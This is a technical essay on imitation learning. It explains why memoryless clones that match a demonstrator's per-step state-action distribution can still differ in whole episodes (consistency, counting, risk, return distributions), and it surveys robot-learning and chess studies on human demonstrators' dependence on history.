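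The divergence can be large even when the distance is small. Suppose a driver passes 1,000 islands. On 99% of her drives she tosses a fresh coin at each island, and on the other 1% she keeps to one side throughout. Her copy always tosses a coin at every island. The divergence is about 9.9 bits, more than for the ten islands, but the distance is only 0.01 because 99% of her drives look like the copy's. The divergence measures how much each step depends on the past, while the distance measures how often the difference appears in an episode.

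A per-step comparison can't detect either. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) proves, for a family of divergences that includes the three used here, that the divergence between trajectory distributions is at least as large as the divergence between state-action distributions. So if the state-action distributions differ, the distributions of whole episodes must differ too, but matching state-action distributions put no limit on how far apart the episode distributions are.

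### Can another memoryless policy do better?

Let $\mu$ be any other memoryless policy, again free to use the step number. Adding and subtracting $\log\tilde\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t)$ inside the sum splits its divergence from the demonstrator into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_E\,\|\,P_\mu)=\sum_t I(A_t;H_t\mid S_t)+\sum_t\sum_s d_t(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde\pi_t(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\mu_t(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

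The mutual information does not depend on $\mu$. The other sum is never negative, and it is zero only if $\mu$ agrees with the copy in every state the demonstrator visits. So no memoryless policy is closer to the demonstrator in this divergence than the copy is. *Optimal prediction of Markov chains with and without spectral gap* (2021) gives the general result as a well-known formula, in which conditional mutual information is the smallest possible divergence for any prediction that ignores the past.

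Behavioural cloning reaches the same policy. It picks the policy that gives the demonstrator's recorded actions the highest average log-probability, and her own part of the divergence is fixed, so this is the same as minimising $\mathrm{KL}(P_E\,\|\,P_\mu)$. With unlimited data, a memoryless clone therefore becomes the Markov projection. (If the clone cannot use the step number, it becomes the version that pools the steps without discounting.)

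In *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*, Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2023) discuss a robot that can go round an obstacle on either side, and observe that human demonstrators correlate their actions with the past in order to commit to one. Their target for imitation is nevertheless the distribution of actions given recent states, averaged over everything earlier. Their guarantee for such demonstrators covers the distribution at each time step, not the distribution over whole episodes.

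The copy is the best memoryless policy by $\mathrm{KL}(P_E\,\|\,P_\mu)$, but not by total variation distance. On the street with ten islands, a policy that always goes left has a total variation distance of 0.5 from the demonstrator, compared with 0.998 for the copy, and every drive it produces is one of hers. Its KL divergence is still infinite, because half of her drives have probability zero under it.

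Swapping the two arguments reverses the ranking. $\mathrm{KL}(P_\mu\,\|\,P_E)$ is 1 bit for the policy that always goes left and infinite for the copy, because the copy produces drives that she never would. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls minimising $\mathrm{KL}(P_E\,\|\,P_\mu)$ an M-projection and the swapped version an I-projection, and describes imitation based on the I-projection as an interesting research direction.

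A per-step discriminator pushes training away from the policy that always goes left. That policy never produces the pair "island, right", so the optimal discriminator returns 1 for that pair, where GAIL's reward $-\log(1-D)$ has no upper limit. Training therefore rewards the policy for going right more often, until it chooses left or right independently and with equal probability at every island. Its choices then vary as the demonstrator's do, but they are no longer consistent within each drive.

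### Which deviations go unpenalised?

A per-step discriminator penalises an imitator for taking an action too often or too rarely in some state, but not for changing which actions occur together in an episode. By the formula, such changes are possible wherever the recorded state omits some of the past that helps predict the action. Memoryless cloning ends at the same policy, so robots trained by cloning on one or two camera frames show what these deviations look like in practice, though they also make ordinary errors.

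A policy that chooses independently at each step can abandon a plan it has just started, even if each choice is valid by itself. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *IntentVLA* that if $M$ options look equally good in the current state, two successive independent choices disagree with probability $1-1/M$. They built twelve simulated tasks in which nearly identical images require different next actions. A model that saw only the current image succeeded in 9.0% of attempts, and their model, which also receives recent frames, succeeded in 45.8%.

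In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) saw a robot in a simulated kitchen reach for a light switch, turn abruptly towards a knob and collide. In *ElevateHead*, Yang (2026) counted how often a simulated robot changed route around an obstacle it could pass on either side. A controller that committed to a side in only 22% of episodes changed route 1.38 times per episode when it replanned at every step. After a fix, it committed in 81% of episodes and changed route 0.35 times per episode. Its success rate rose from 74% to 91%, although Yang had developed the fix on this same task.

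Better modelling of the current state does not prevent switching. *IMLE Policy* (2025) describes switching as inherent to any model that accurately captures several ways of acting. A model that averaged them would not switch, but it might steer straight into the obstacle.

**Omitted and repeated actions.** Counting is another case like the strap check. *RoboMME* (Dai, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested robots in simulation on two tasks, picking up a cube and swinging one back and forth, each to be done a stated number of times. A policy without memory succeeded in 43% of attempts at the first task and 36% at the second. The same base model with a memory of frames from the whole episode reached 87% and 92%.

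The step number can partly replace a count of completed repetitions. Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, found that elapsed time alone predicts how many repetitions a demonstration has completed, with 89% accuracy for picking and 80% for swinging. This stops working when the pace changes. When they multiplied the time stamps by 1.5 in a policy whose memory consists of time-stamped frames, its successes on the picking task fell from 47 to 18 out of 50, and every failure was an early stop. When they halved the time stamps, the policy did extra repetitions.

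Suppose a driver checks her mirror and then signals, either at steps 1 and 2 or at steps 3 and 4, with equal probability. The recorded state shows neither action. An imitator that matches her at every step checks the mirror with probability 1/2 at step 1 and at step 3, and signals with probability 1/2 at step 2 and at step 4, all independently. On one drive in eight, it does nothing at step 1, signals at step 2 and checks the mirror at step 3, so it signals before checking.

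A copy can match a driver at every step and still get the lengths of her runs and pauses wrong. Suppose she always waits exactly three seconds at a stop sign, which produces 30 identical lines in a log with ten lines a second. If her arrival times vary widely, the step number does not show how long she has been waiting, so the copy moves off with probability 1/30 at each line. As in the looping example, only the average is right, and 16% of the copy's waits last half a second or less while 13% last more than six seconds.

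Zeng and colleagues describe the same difficulty in policies that receive two frames and so cannot tell how long a pause has lasted. Their robots also hovered over a table leg, repeating the demonstrators' approach movements, and ran out of time before picking it up.

**Inconsistent style.** Suppose a dataset pools drives by two people, and each drive has ten merging points. One driver lets other cars in 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. The imitator does so half the time, independently at each point, so it is usually moderately polite, letting cars in at four to six of the ten points on 66% of its drives. The two real drivers do that on 1.3% of theirs.

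On a narrow road, a driver meets an oncoming car. Half of the time she flashes her lights and waits, and otherwise she drives on without flashing. If the state at the next step does not include the flash, a copy that matches her at every step flashes its lights and then drives on in a quarter of such meetings, even though the other driver has taken the flash as an offer to wait.

**Combinations of common events.** Another lorry driver skips the strap check on a fifth of runs and takes a steep short cut on a fifth, but never does both on the same run. If the log at the turning doesn't show whether he checked the straps, his copy does both on 4% of runs. The total variation distance is only 0.08 and the divergence 0.07 bits, so the imitation is close by either measure. Over a hundred runs, though, the copy has a 98% chance of taking the steep short cut with unchecked straps at least once.

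## When does the difference between episodes matter?

For a large class of costs, the copy does exactly as well as the demonstrator. Someone who judges drivers by their average costs may therefore have no reason to mind that the copy zigzags between traffic islands and forgets whether it has checked the straps.

### Costs that add up

A cost is additive if it is a sum of terms that each depend on one state-action pair. Fuel is an example, since each line of the log adds a little to the total. Let $c_h(s,a)$ be the cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, and each of those needs only the probabilities of single pairs:

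$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_h c_h(s_h,a_h)\Big]=\sum_h\mathbb{E}\big[c_h(s_h,a_h)\big]=\sum_h\sum_{s,a}d_h(s,a)\,c_h(s,a)$$

The demonstrator and the copy have the same $d_h$, so their expected totals are equal. (For discounted costs, $\rho$ takes the place of $d_h$.)

The equality holds for every additive cost at once, including ones the demonstrator cares about but could not write down, so nobody has to know the cost function. Lazzati and Metelli trace the argument to Abbeel and Ng (2004). The equality also holds approximately when the occupancies are close but not identical. If the cost of each step lies between 0 and 1, and the imitator's occupancy at each step is within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's, then their expected total costs over $H$ steps differ by at most $H\varepsilon$.

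Additive costs can also capture some outcomes of a whole episode, such as whether a drive ends in a crash. If the log has a state "crashed" that a car never leaves, the probability that a drive ends in a crash is the occupancy of that state at the last step, so the copy crashes exactly as often as the demonstrator. The copy also matches the expected number of times she takes an action in a given state. If that number is small, the copy rarely takes the action there, because the probability that something happens at least once is never more than the expected number of times it happens.

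An imitator that matches the demonstrator's occupancy also meets every limit on expected totals that she meets. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) discuss constrained problems, where the goal is to maximise one expected total while keeping others within limits, and note that a single reward function generally cannot replace such a goal.

If the demonstrator cares only about additive costs, and the log records everything those costs depend on, then her memory does not lower her expected cost, because the copy achieves the same expected cost without memory. Her dependence on the past might be a habit or a way of choosing between equally good options.

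### What an average leaves out

Suppose that swerving from side to side between traffic islands wears the tyres. The wear depends on two successive choices, and the log of the second doesn't include the first, so the wear is not additive in the recorded state. The commuter with two ramps has a similar problem, because staying behind slow traffic is worse for her on mornings when she is late. Her copy overtakes as often as she does, but often on the wrong mornings.

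Even for an additive cost, the guarantee covers only the average. Suppose each loop in the looping example takes a minute. The demonstrator always spends nine minutes, while her copy spends nine minutes on average, with a standard deviation of about 9.5 minutes. In the worst 10% of its episodes, the copy spends an average of 31 minutes. This average total cost over the worst 10% of episodes is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level 0.1. Insurers and hospitals have good reason to care about such figures.

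The guarantee also doesn't cover rules about a single episode. The copy meets a limit of one strap check per run on average, because that is a limit on an expected total. But it makes more than one check in about a quarter of runs, so it breaks a rule allowing at most one on any run. Similarly, the driver never drives on after flashing her lights, but her copy does so in a quarter of meetings.

Judgements of consistency are harder still, because no per-step reward can express some of them even for memoryless policies. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) give the example of a grid on which the task is "always move the same direction". A Markov reward is one that depends only on the current step, and they show that no such reward makes the four consistent policies better than all the others. Two traffic islands are enough to see why. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$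 be the rewards at the two islands, and let L and R be the sides. Then

$$\big[r_1(L)+r_2(L)\big]+\big[r_1(R)+r_2(R)\big]=\big[r_1(L)+r_2(R)\big]+\big[r_1(R)+r_2(L)\big]$$

The left side adds up the rewards of the two consistent drives, and the right side adds up the rewards of the two that switch. If both consistent drives earn the highest possible reward, both switching drives must earn it too.

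In small problems, there is often no Markov reward that makes exactly the acceptable policies optimal. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some sets had no such reward. The share of sets that had one fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another.

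Using several rewards helps with part of the problem. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some collection of Markov rewards can characterise any set of deterministic memoryless policies. A per-step discriminator can likewise distinguish a policy that always goes left from one that switches, because their occupancy measures differ. But the demonstrator who picks one side by a coin toss has the same occupancy measure as her copy. Every per-step reward therefore gives them the same expected total, so adding more rewards cannot separate them.

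### Matching the whole distribution of totals

Lazzati and Metelli propose a stricter target than the average. Their imitator should reproduce the demonstrator's return distribution, which gives the probability of each possible total reward over an episode. (A reward is a cost with the sign reversed.) They measure the gap with the Wasserstein distance. For two distributions of a number, with $F_p(x)$ the probability that $p$ gives to values up to $x$, it is

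$$W(p,q)=\int\big|F_p(x)-F_q(x)\big|\,dx$$

This is the least average distance that probability must move along the number line to turn $p$ into $q$. Unlike total variation distance, it treats an error of a penny as smaller than an error of a pound. Lazzati and Metelli chose it partly because the number of demonstrations needed to match totals in total variation can grow exponentially with episode length.

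A small Wasserstein distance between two return distributions limits how much their variances and CVaRs can differ, whereas occupancy matching does not. If the distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the means differ by at most $\varepsilon$ and the CVaRs at level $\alpha$ by at most $\varepsilon/\alpha$. With $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the variances differ by at most $4H\varepsilon$.

Memoryless policies can miss this target badly in just three steps. In Lazzati and Metelli's construction, the demonstrator moves from a starting state to one of two states with equal probability. One gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, whatever she does there. Both lead to the same final state, where one action gives 0 and the other gives 1. She picks the action that brings her total reward to exactly 1. Similarly, if a bridge charged a pound on random mornings, a commuter with a fixed budget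 might use a paid car park only when the bridge had been free.

A memoryless policy can't see what the earlier state paid. Suppose it picks the action that pays 0 with probability $\alpha$.

| Total reward | Demonstrator | Memoryless policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $\alpha/2$ |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0 | $(1-\alpha)/2$ |

Between 0 and 1, the two cumulative probabilities differ by $\alpha/2$, and between 1 and 2 they differ by $(1-\alpha)/2$. The Wasserstein distance is the sum of these differences, which is 1/2 for every $\alpha$. With $\alpha=1/2$ the policy is the Markov projection, and its average total matches the demonstrator's.

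A demonstrator could reasonably behave this way if she wants a high total reward but dislikes variance, a case for which Bowling and colleagues use almost the same set-up. Suppose she values a policy at its mean total reward minus $\lambda$ times its variance. Always compensating gives a mean of 1 and no variance, so its value is 1. The best memoryless policy always takes the action that gives a reward of 1, which results in a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its value is $1.5-\lambda/4$. If $\lambda$ is greater than 2, compensating is better than any memoryless policy.

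### Adding the running total

The remedy in this example is to give the policy the reward earned so far in the episode as an input. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this is always enough to match the return distribution, whatever the demonstrator remembers. Their policy chooses each action in state $s$ at step $h$ with running total $g$ with the same frequency as the demonstrator did under those conditions.

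This is the Markov projection again, with the pair $(s,g)$ as the state. The next pair depends only on the current pair and the action, because the new running total is $g$ plus the reward just earned. The projection theorem therefore applies, and the policy reaches each pair $(s,g)$ at each step with the same probability as the demonstrator. The final total is the running total at the last step plus the last reward, so its distribution is also the same for both.

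Running totals can take too many values to store. In the worst case every history has a different total, so the policy in effect stores the whole episode. Lazzati and Metelli therefore round each reward to a multiple of some small number $\theta$. Rounding causes an error of at most $H\theta$ in Wasserstein distance, and the memory the policy needs grows in proportion to $1/\theta$.

They tested the idea on sets of 50 randomly generated problems. The demonstrators were memoryless in one set, and in the others their action probabilities depended on the whole history through randomly drawn weights. They compared their method, behavioural cloning with the rounded running total added to the state, with ordinary memoryless cloning. The figures below are average Wasserstein distances from the demonstrator's return distribution, for problems with two states and two actions.

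| Demonstrator | Steps | Method | 20 demonstrations | 300 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| with memory | 5 | with running total | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| with memory | 5 | memoryless cloning | 0.099 | 0.072 | 0.068 |
| with memory | 20 | with running total | 0.193 | 0.046 | 0.012 |
| with memory | 20 | memoryless cloning | 0.208 | 0.156 | 0.151 |
| memoryless | 5 | with running total | 0.102 | 0.026 | 0.004 |
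| memoryless | 5 | memoryless cloning | 0.085 | 0.021 | 0.003 |

When the demonstrator has memory, ordinary cloning stops improving after a few hundred demonstrations. In the five-step problems it levelled off at 0.068, as did another memoryless method that also knew the environment's transition probabilities. This is what one would expect of methods that converge on the Markov projection. When the demonstrator is memoryless, the ranking reverses, because the running total splits the data into smaller groups for no benefit.

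Memory also helped little when data were scarce relative to the size of the problem. With 300 states and five actions, even 10,000 demonstrations left the two cloning methods at 0.166 and 0.174.

The error from missing memory in the five-step problems is small, since totals there can range from 0 to 5. But these demonstrators' memories were random, and nothing made them use the past to steer the total. A person who compensates on purpose, like the commuter with the budget, could produce a much larger error. Lazzati and Metelli also gave the method the reward function, which imitators of people usually lack.

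### Earlier work on risk

*RAIL* (Santara, Naik and colleagues, 2017), an early paper on adversarial imitation, compared GAIL's imitators with their demonstrators on five simulated control tasks and found that the imitators often had more very bad episodes. On the humanoid task, the average reward in the worst tenth of episodes was about 4,590 for the demonstrator and 1,300 for GAIL. The paper's own algorithm, which adds a CVaR penalty to GAIL's objective, reached 4,640. These figures were estimated from 50 episodes, so each is an average over about five.

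The extra failures in this result must come from imperfect training, not from memory in the demonstrators. The demonstrators were Ho and Ermon's trained policies, which act on the current state alone. If GAIL had matched their occupancy exactly, it would have matched their bad episodes too.

In *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018) used the same GAIL code and did not see such poor results. They also objected that the earlier algorithm ignores how much risk the demonstrator takes, because it compares the imitator's worst episodes with the demonstrator's average ones. Their version compares the imitator's risk with the demonstrator's. On a pole-balancing task with added noise, the average reward in the worst 30% of episodes was 294 for the demonstrator, 208 for their method and 109 for GAIL.

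Lacotte and colleagues also prove that a small error in occupancy can produce a large error in risk. If two occupancy measures are within Wasserstein distance $\delta$, the worst-case gap in CVaR at level $\alpha$ is at least $\delta/\alpha$. For the worst 5% of episodes, this lower bound is $20\delta$. The theorem concerns memoryless policies whose occupancies differ slightly, whereas the copy's difficulty remains even when $\delta$ is zero.

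Both groups restricted the imitator to policies that use only the current state. Lazzati and Metelli point out that the best policy for such an objective generally depends on past rewards, even if the reward function is known. An objective that compares risk could capture the difference between the budgeting commuter's constant totals and her copy's varying ones, but a memoryless imitator could not respond to it.

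### Can a larger state make every cost additive?

A defender of per-step matching can reply that the running total is one instance of a general trick. Any cost or reward defined on whole episodes becomes additive if the state contains enough of the past. Bowling and colleagues give the construction. Let $u(h)$ be the value of a history $h$, and give each new step $x$ the reward

$$r(x\mid h)=u(hx)-u(h)$$

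where $hx$ is the history with $x$ added at the end. Over an episode the intermediate values cancel, leaving the value of the complete episode minus that of the empty history. So the reply is correct as mathematics.

However, this reward depends on the entire history, as Bowling and colleagues stress. If the state is the entire history, the occupancy measure at the last step gives the probability of every complete episode. Matching it means matching the trajectory distribution, so looking at single steps is no longer simpler.

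The reply is more useful when a short summary of the past is enough. Lazzati and Metelli sketch a general version of their lemma for any summary that can be updated from its previous value, the current state and the action. A copy that sees both the state and the summary reaches each combination of the two exactly as often as the demonstrator does.

| Property of the episode | What to add to the state |
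|---|---|
| distribution of a total cost | running total, perhaps rounded |
| "at most once" | number of times so far: none, one, or more |
| "never A after B" | whether B has happened |
| same side at every island | side taken at the last island |

Once the state shows whether B has happened, "A after B" is a single state-action pair. The demonstrator never produces it, so a per-step discriminator can learn to give it the lowest possible reward. Both the discriminator and the policy need to see whether B has happened, since a policy that can't see this can only avoid A after B by also avoiding A before B.

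Each added summary of the episode so far corrects only the differences it records. For example, if passing a traffic island on the left costs the same as passing it on the right, adding the running cost doesn't help, and the imitator still switches sides at random.

### Who has to know what to add?

Abel and colleagues consider a designer who has a task in mind and a learner who sees only the reward the designer writes. For any finite environment, they give an efficient algorithm that either finds a Markov reward expressing the task or reports that none exists. The algorithm needs a full description of the environment and of the acceptable behaviour. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them, so a designer who is unsure where the learner will operate may be unable to write a suitable reward.

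Bowling and colleagues identify the condition on the designer's preferences that fails in such cases. When two possible continuations follow the same opening step, a Markov reward can exist only if that step does not reverse the designer's preference between them, though it may weaken it. Someone who wants consistency violates this condition at the second island, because they prefer left after left and right after right. Adding the last side to the state removes the violation. The two groups therefore agree about the mathematics, and the practical question is whether anyone knows which part of the past to add. This also applies to risk. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that Markov rewards cannot express most risk-sensitive tasks.

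Sometimes the designer knows what to track. A haulage company, for example, knows that strap checks matter and can log them. If a designer can't name the reward but can list a few quantities it depends on, Lazzati and Metelli's method still works, with one running total for each quantity. However, each added total multiplies the number of possible combinations. With five steps and rounding to 0.05, one running total has about 100 possible values, and three have about a million combinations. If nothing is known about the reward, Lazzati and Metelli prove that a moderate number of demonstrations is enough in principle, provided the transition probabilities are known, but they have no practical algorithm.

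People turn to imitation because they can't write down the reward, but choosing what to add to the state requires knowing part of that reward. This is easier than defining good driving, since a designer can name an event that matters without specifying how much it matters. The designer still has to think of the event beforehand, though. Few people would list how long a driver hangs back after someone cuts in as part of normal driving, although many passengers would notice if a car got it wrong.

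## Do human demonstrators really depend on more than the recorded state?

The commuter and the lorry drivers depend on the past by construction. Whether real people do has to be checked in recordings of their behaviour. The relevant quantity is again $I(A_t;H_t\mid S_t)$, which measures how much the earlier lines of a log help predict the next action, given the current state. If it is zero at every step, a per-step discriminator misses nothing.

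### Sources of dependence on the past

Very different things can make this quantity positive. In each case, one more field in the log would bring it back to zero.

| Source | Example | Field that would make the driver memoryless |
|---|---|---|
| memory of an event | she hangs back after a car cuts in | time since the last cut-in |
| plan chosen early | she keeps to one side of the traffic islands | the side she chose |
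| pauses and pace | she waits exactly three seconds at a stop sign | time spent waiting |
| fatigue | she slows down in the second hour | time since the trip began |
| learning | she merges more smoothly in June than in January | date |
| pooled demonstrators | one driver is polite and another is pushy | driver's name |

Whether a demonstrator depends on the past is therefore relative to what the log contains. In an experiment in *Learning non-Markovian Decision-Making from State-only Sequences* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023), the recorded state is the position of a point that traces a cubic curve from left to right. The next move depends on the curve's first three derivatives, which can be computed from four successive positions but not from one. With spacing $h$ between positions, the third derivative is $(y_t-3y_{t-1}+3y_{t-2}-y_{t-3})/h^3$. If the log included the derivatives, the demonstrator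 would be memoryless.

Pooling creates the dependence even if nobody in the dataset has a memory. Suppose driver $k$ follows the memoryless policy $\pi_k$. The best prediction from the history is then a weighted average of the drivers' policies:

$$P(a_t\mid h_t)=\sum_k P(k\mid h_t)\,\pi_k(a_t\mid s_t),\qquad P(k\mid h_t)\propto P(k)\prod_{i<t}\pi_k(a_i\mid s_i)$$

Earlier actions help to identify the driver. Suppose the data contains equally many drives from the two drivers, one of whom lets other cars in 90% of the time and the other 10%. At the first merging point, the best estimate of the probability that the driver lets the car in is 50%. If the driver does so, the probability that this is the polite driver rises to 0.9, and the probability of letting in the next car rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. On average, the first choice gives 0.32 bits of information about the second. After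 many merging points, the earlier choices give about 0.53 bits about each new one.

If a log doesn't record who gave each demonstration, it cannot always show whether one person was following a plan or the data combines several people with different habits. For example, a driver who tosses a coin before each trip and then passes every island on the same side can produce the same log as two drivers, one who always goes left and one who always goes right.

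People also change their plans partway through a task. *IDIL* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2024) models a person whose actions depend on the current state and on a hidden intent, such as which landmark to visit next, that can change during the task. Because many such models have the same state-action occupancy, *IDIL* matches an occupancy measure that includes the inferred intent.

### What a gain from history measures

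The natural experiment is to fit two predictors of the next action, one from the current line and one from the whole history, and compare them on drives that neither has been trained on. Let $L_S$ and $L_H$ be their average negative log-probabilities of the real action. Each equals the unavoidable uncertainty plus a fitting error $\varepsilon$, which is never negative, so

$$L_S-L_H=I(A_t;H_t\mid S_t)+\varepsilon_S-\varepsilon_H$$

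A poor memoryless predictor makes the past look more useful than it is, while a poor history predictor hides a real dependence on it. The second problem is common because the history predictor has many more inputs but no more data to learn from. If knowing the past would reduce the best achievable loss by 0.32 bits, but the memoryless predictor's loss is 0.05 bits above its minimum and the history predictor's is 0.40 bits above its own, the measured gain is 0.32 + 0.05 − 0.40 = −0.03 bits, and the driver looks memoryless.

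Robotics papers usually report how often the imitator completes the task. Like the reward totals for GAIL, this is a poor measure of how similar the imitator is to the demonstrator.

### Recurrent and memoryless cloning

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, compared behavioural cloning with a memoryless policy and with a recurrent network, which carries a running summary of earlier steps. People controlled simulated robot arms remotely. For each task, one experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations, and six operators of varying skill each recorded 50. The recordings included both exact object positions and camera images, so policies could be trained on either. The figures are success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs.

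| Task | Operators | Positions, memoryless | Positions, recurrent | Images, memoryless | Images, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| move a can | one | 95.3 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 98.0 |
| move a can | six | 86.0 | 100.0 | 85.3 | 96.0 |
| fit a nut on a rod | one | 78.7 | 84.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| fit a nut on a rod | six | 52.7 | 78.0 | 46.0 | 76.7 |
| hand over a hammer | one | 17.3 | 71.3 | 55.3 | 72.0 |
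| hand over a hammer | six | 11.3 | 65.3 | 18.7 | 42.0 |
| hang up a tool | one | 29.3 | 19.3 | 20.0 | 67.3 |

The recurrent network did better in 13 of the 14 comparisons, but the size of its gain is weak evidence about the operators' memories. For the single operator handing over the hammer, the gain was 54 points with exact positions and 17 with images. For the tool, it was −10 with exact positions and +47 with images. The people and their demonstrations were the same with both kinds of input, so these differences must come from the recorded state or from the learning.

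In the three tasks with both kinds of dataset, the recurrent network's gain was never smaller with six operators than with one, and it was usually larger. We would expect this from pooling operators, but differences in skill could also explain it. On the can task with exact positions, the recurrent network gained 35 points on demonstrations from the two least experienced operators and 16 on those from the two most experienced. Novices may hesitate and retry more, which would make each one's actions depend more on the past.

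The machine-generated data are a weaker control than they appear. Mandlekar and colleagues produced them only for the two easiest tasks, by running snapshots of a reinforcement learner from different stages of training. On these data, the recurrent network gained 5.4 points on one task and 4.0 on the other, with a spread between runs of about 3 points. On the can task, it gained 4.7 points with the single human operator's data, about the same as with the machine's. Actions pooled from snapshots with different skill levels can also depend on the past, for the reason given above.

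One way to check whether history merely replaces missing measurements is to add those measurements to the recorded state. When Mandlekar and colleagues added joint positions and velocities, the success rates of recurrent policies that used exact object positions fell by 49% to 88% of their previous level. More information cannot hurt an ideal learner. The researchers suspect that the networks overfitted to the extra inputs.

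### Action chunking

Most robot policies now handle history dependence indirectly, through action chunking. The policy predicts a sequence of actions from one observation and carries out some or all of it before taking another, so actions within a chunk can depend on each other. On the street with ten traffic islands, the share of drives without a switch rises from the copy's 0.2% to 6.25% if the policy plans two islands at a time from the demonstrator's distribution. It reaches 50% with chunks of five and 100% with a single chunk of ten. However, the policy cannot respond to anything that happens during a chunk.

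*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduced action chunking in its current form, for a two-armed robot controlled 50 times a second. One reason was that people pause mid-demonstration, and memoryless policies reproduce these pauses badly. The paper tested chunk lengths on two simulated tasks, each with human and with scripted demonstrations. Success averaged 1% without chunking, 44% with chunks of 100 actions (two seconds), and slightly less with longer chunks. Since half of the settings used scripted data, the average cannot show that chunking helps because of human memory.

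Another of their experiments compares scripted and human demonstrations. During training, their network computes a style variable from the demonstrator's sequence of actions, and when the robot runs, they set this variable to zero. Removing the variable made almost no difference with the scripted demonstrations, which were deterministic, but with human demonstrations success fell from 35.3% to 2%. The human demonstrators' actions over the next two seconds therefore vary in ways that the current images and joint positions do not explain. But a demonstrator with no memory who chose at random would also produce such variation, so the experiment is not evidence of memory.

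Later groups got conflicting results with chunking, and *Bidirectional Decoding* (Liu, Hamid and colleagues, 2024) explains why. In its simulation, a demonstrator steps forward along a row of eleven positions, pausing at the middle one until the last five positions visited were all the middle one. The demonstrator's memory stayed the same while the rate at which steps failed at random varied. When every step forward worked, a policy with chunks of ten matched the demonstrator's distribution of pauses exactly. When 20% of steps failed, a policy with chunks of five matched it best, and when 40% failed, the policy without chunking did.

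The same reversal appeared in a policy for pushing a T-shaped block. It succeeded in 64.0% of attempts when it carried out whole chunks of actions and in 48.9% when it replanned at every step. With strong noise added to its movements, it succeeded in 13.0% of attempts with whole chunks and 29.5% with replanning. Whether chunking helps therefore depends on how predictable the environment is as well as on how the demonstrator behaves.

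Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) examined human data more directly in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, using a benchmark of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. If the demonstrators acted only on what the current image shows, an earlier image could not predict their actions better than the current one. Yet earlier images predicted the actions better at every delay shorter than 18 steps, and the image from ten steps earlier predicted them best. An obvious explanation is that people take time to react. This is good evidence of history dependence, but it comes from comparing fitted networks, so the error terms in the formula above still apply.

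Lazzati and colleagues also found that, on these tasks, a policy that predicts one action at a time from an old image matched or beat chunking. Such a policy chooses afresh at every step, so this result undermines the usual account that chunking works by committing to a plan. They attribute the success of chunking to its ability to capture delays, reduce the build-up of errors, and act like an average over many predictors with different delays. They also cite theoretical work in which chunking helps even when the demonstrator is deterministic and memoryless. The 2023 improvement in performance still stands, and nearly all large robot policies use chunks, but that improvement is no longer good evidence that demonstrators follow plans.

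### Chess

Missing sensors are not a concern for the game of chess itself, because the board, the side to move, and a few details about castling, en passant captures and repetition determine everything that can legally happen next. Past moves can still help predict a person's choice, since players follow plans and respond to what has just happened.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a network that predicts the moves of human chess players at a chosen skill level. Giving it the previous twelve half-moves, six by each side, significantly improved its accuracy. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports newer figures for 884,049 positions from online games.

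| Model | Parameters | Uses past positions | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 | 23 million | no | 52.0% |
| Maia-3, small | 5 million | yes | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, medium | 23 million | yes | 56.6% |
| Maia-3, large | 79 million | yes | 57.1% |

The medium Maia-3 has the same number of parameters as Maia-2 but a different design, so an unknown share of the 4.6-point difference comes from history. The 2020 comparison isolates the effect of history better because it involves a single design.

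These games come from many players, so part of the gain may be due to pooling. Monroe and colleagues give their model both players' ratings, but people with the same rating have different styles, and the paper cites earlier work that reliably identified individual players from a few of their games. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) and *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) adapt a general model to one player. Training on one player at a time and checking whether past moves still improve the prediction would separate memory from pooling. Chess does show that a complete record of the state is not enough to make a dataset of human decisions memoryless.

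### Tasks that require memory

When the right action depends on something that happened earlier and is no longer visible, anyone who reliably succeeds must be using information from the past, so no experiment on people is needed to show it. Recent benchmarks collect such tasks. The benchmark by Dai and colleagues, which includes the counting tasks described earlier, has 16 tasks and 1,600 demonstrations. *Remember what you did?* (2026) focuses on tasks in which the robot must remember its own physical attempts, because the image does not show its progress.

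Long tasks do not necessarily require memory. *RMBench* (2026), another benchmark, points out that two well-known sets of long tasks keep all the relevant information in view. Results from the memory benchmarks therefore show that memory can be necessary, but not how often ordinary demonstrators use it.

Success on tasks that require memory depends heavily on the learner. *MemoAct* (2026) added a memory module to an existing policy and raised its average success on such tasks from 22.1% to 60.1%. On five RMBench tasks, the policy in *MemBodied* (2026) averaged 50.0% success, 33.2 points more than a comparison policy with a plain recurrent memory. Both policies could retain past information, but they differed in how they stored it. On three tasks with a real robot, MemBodied raised success from 3.33% to only 26.67%.

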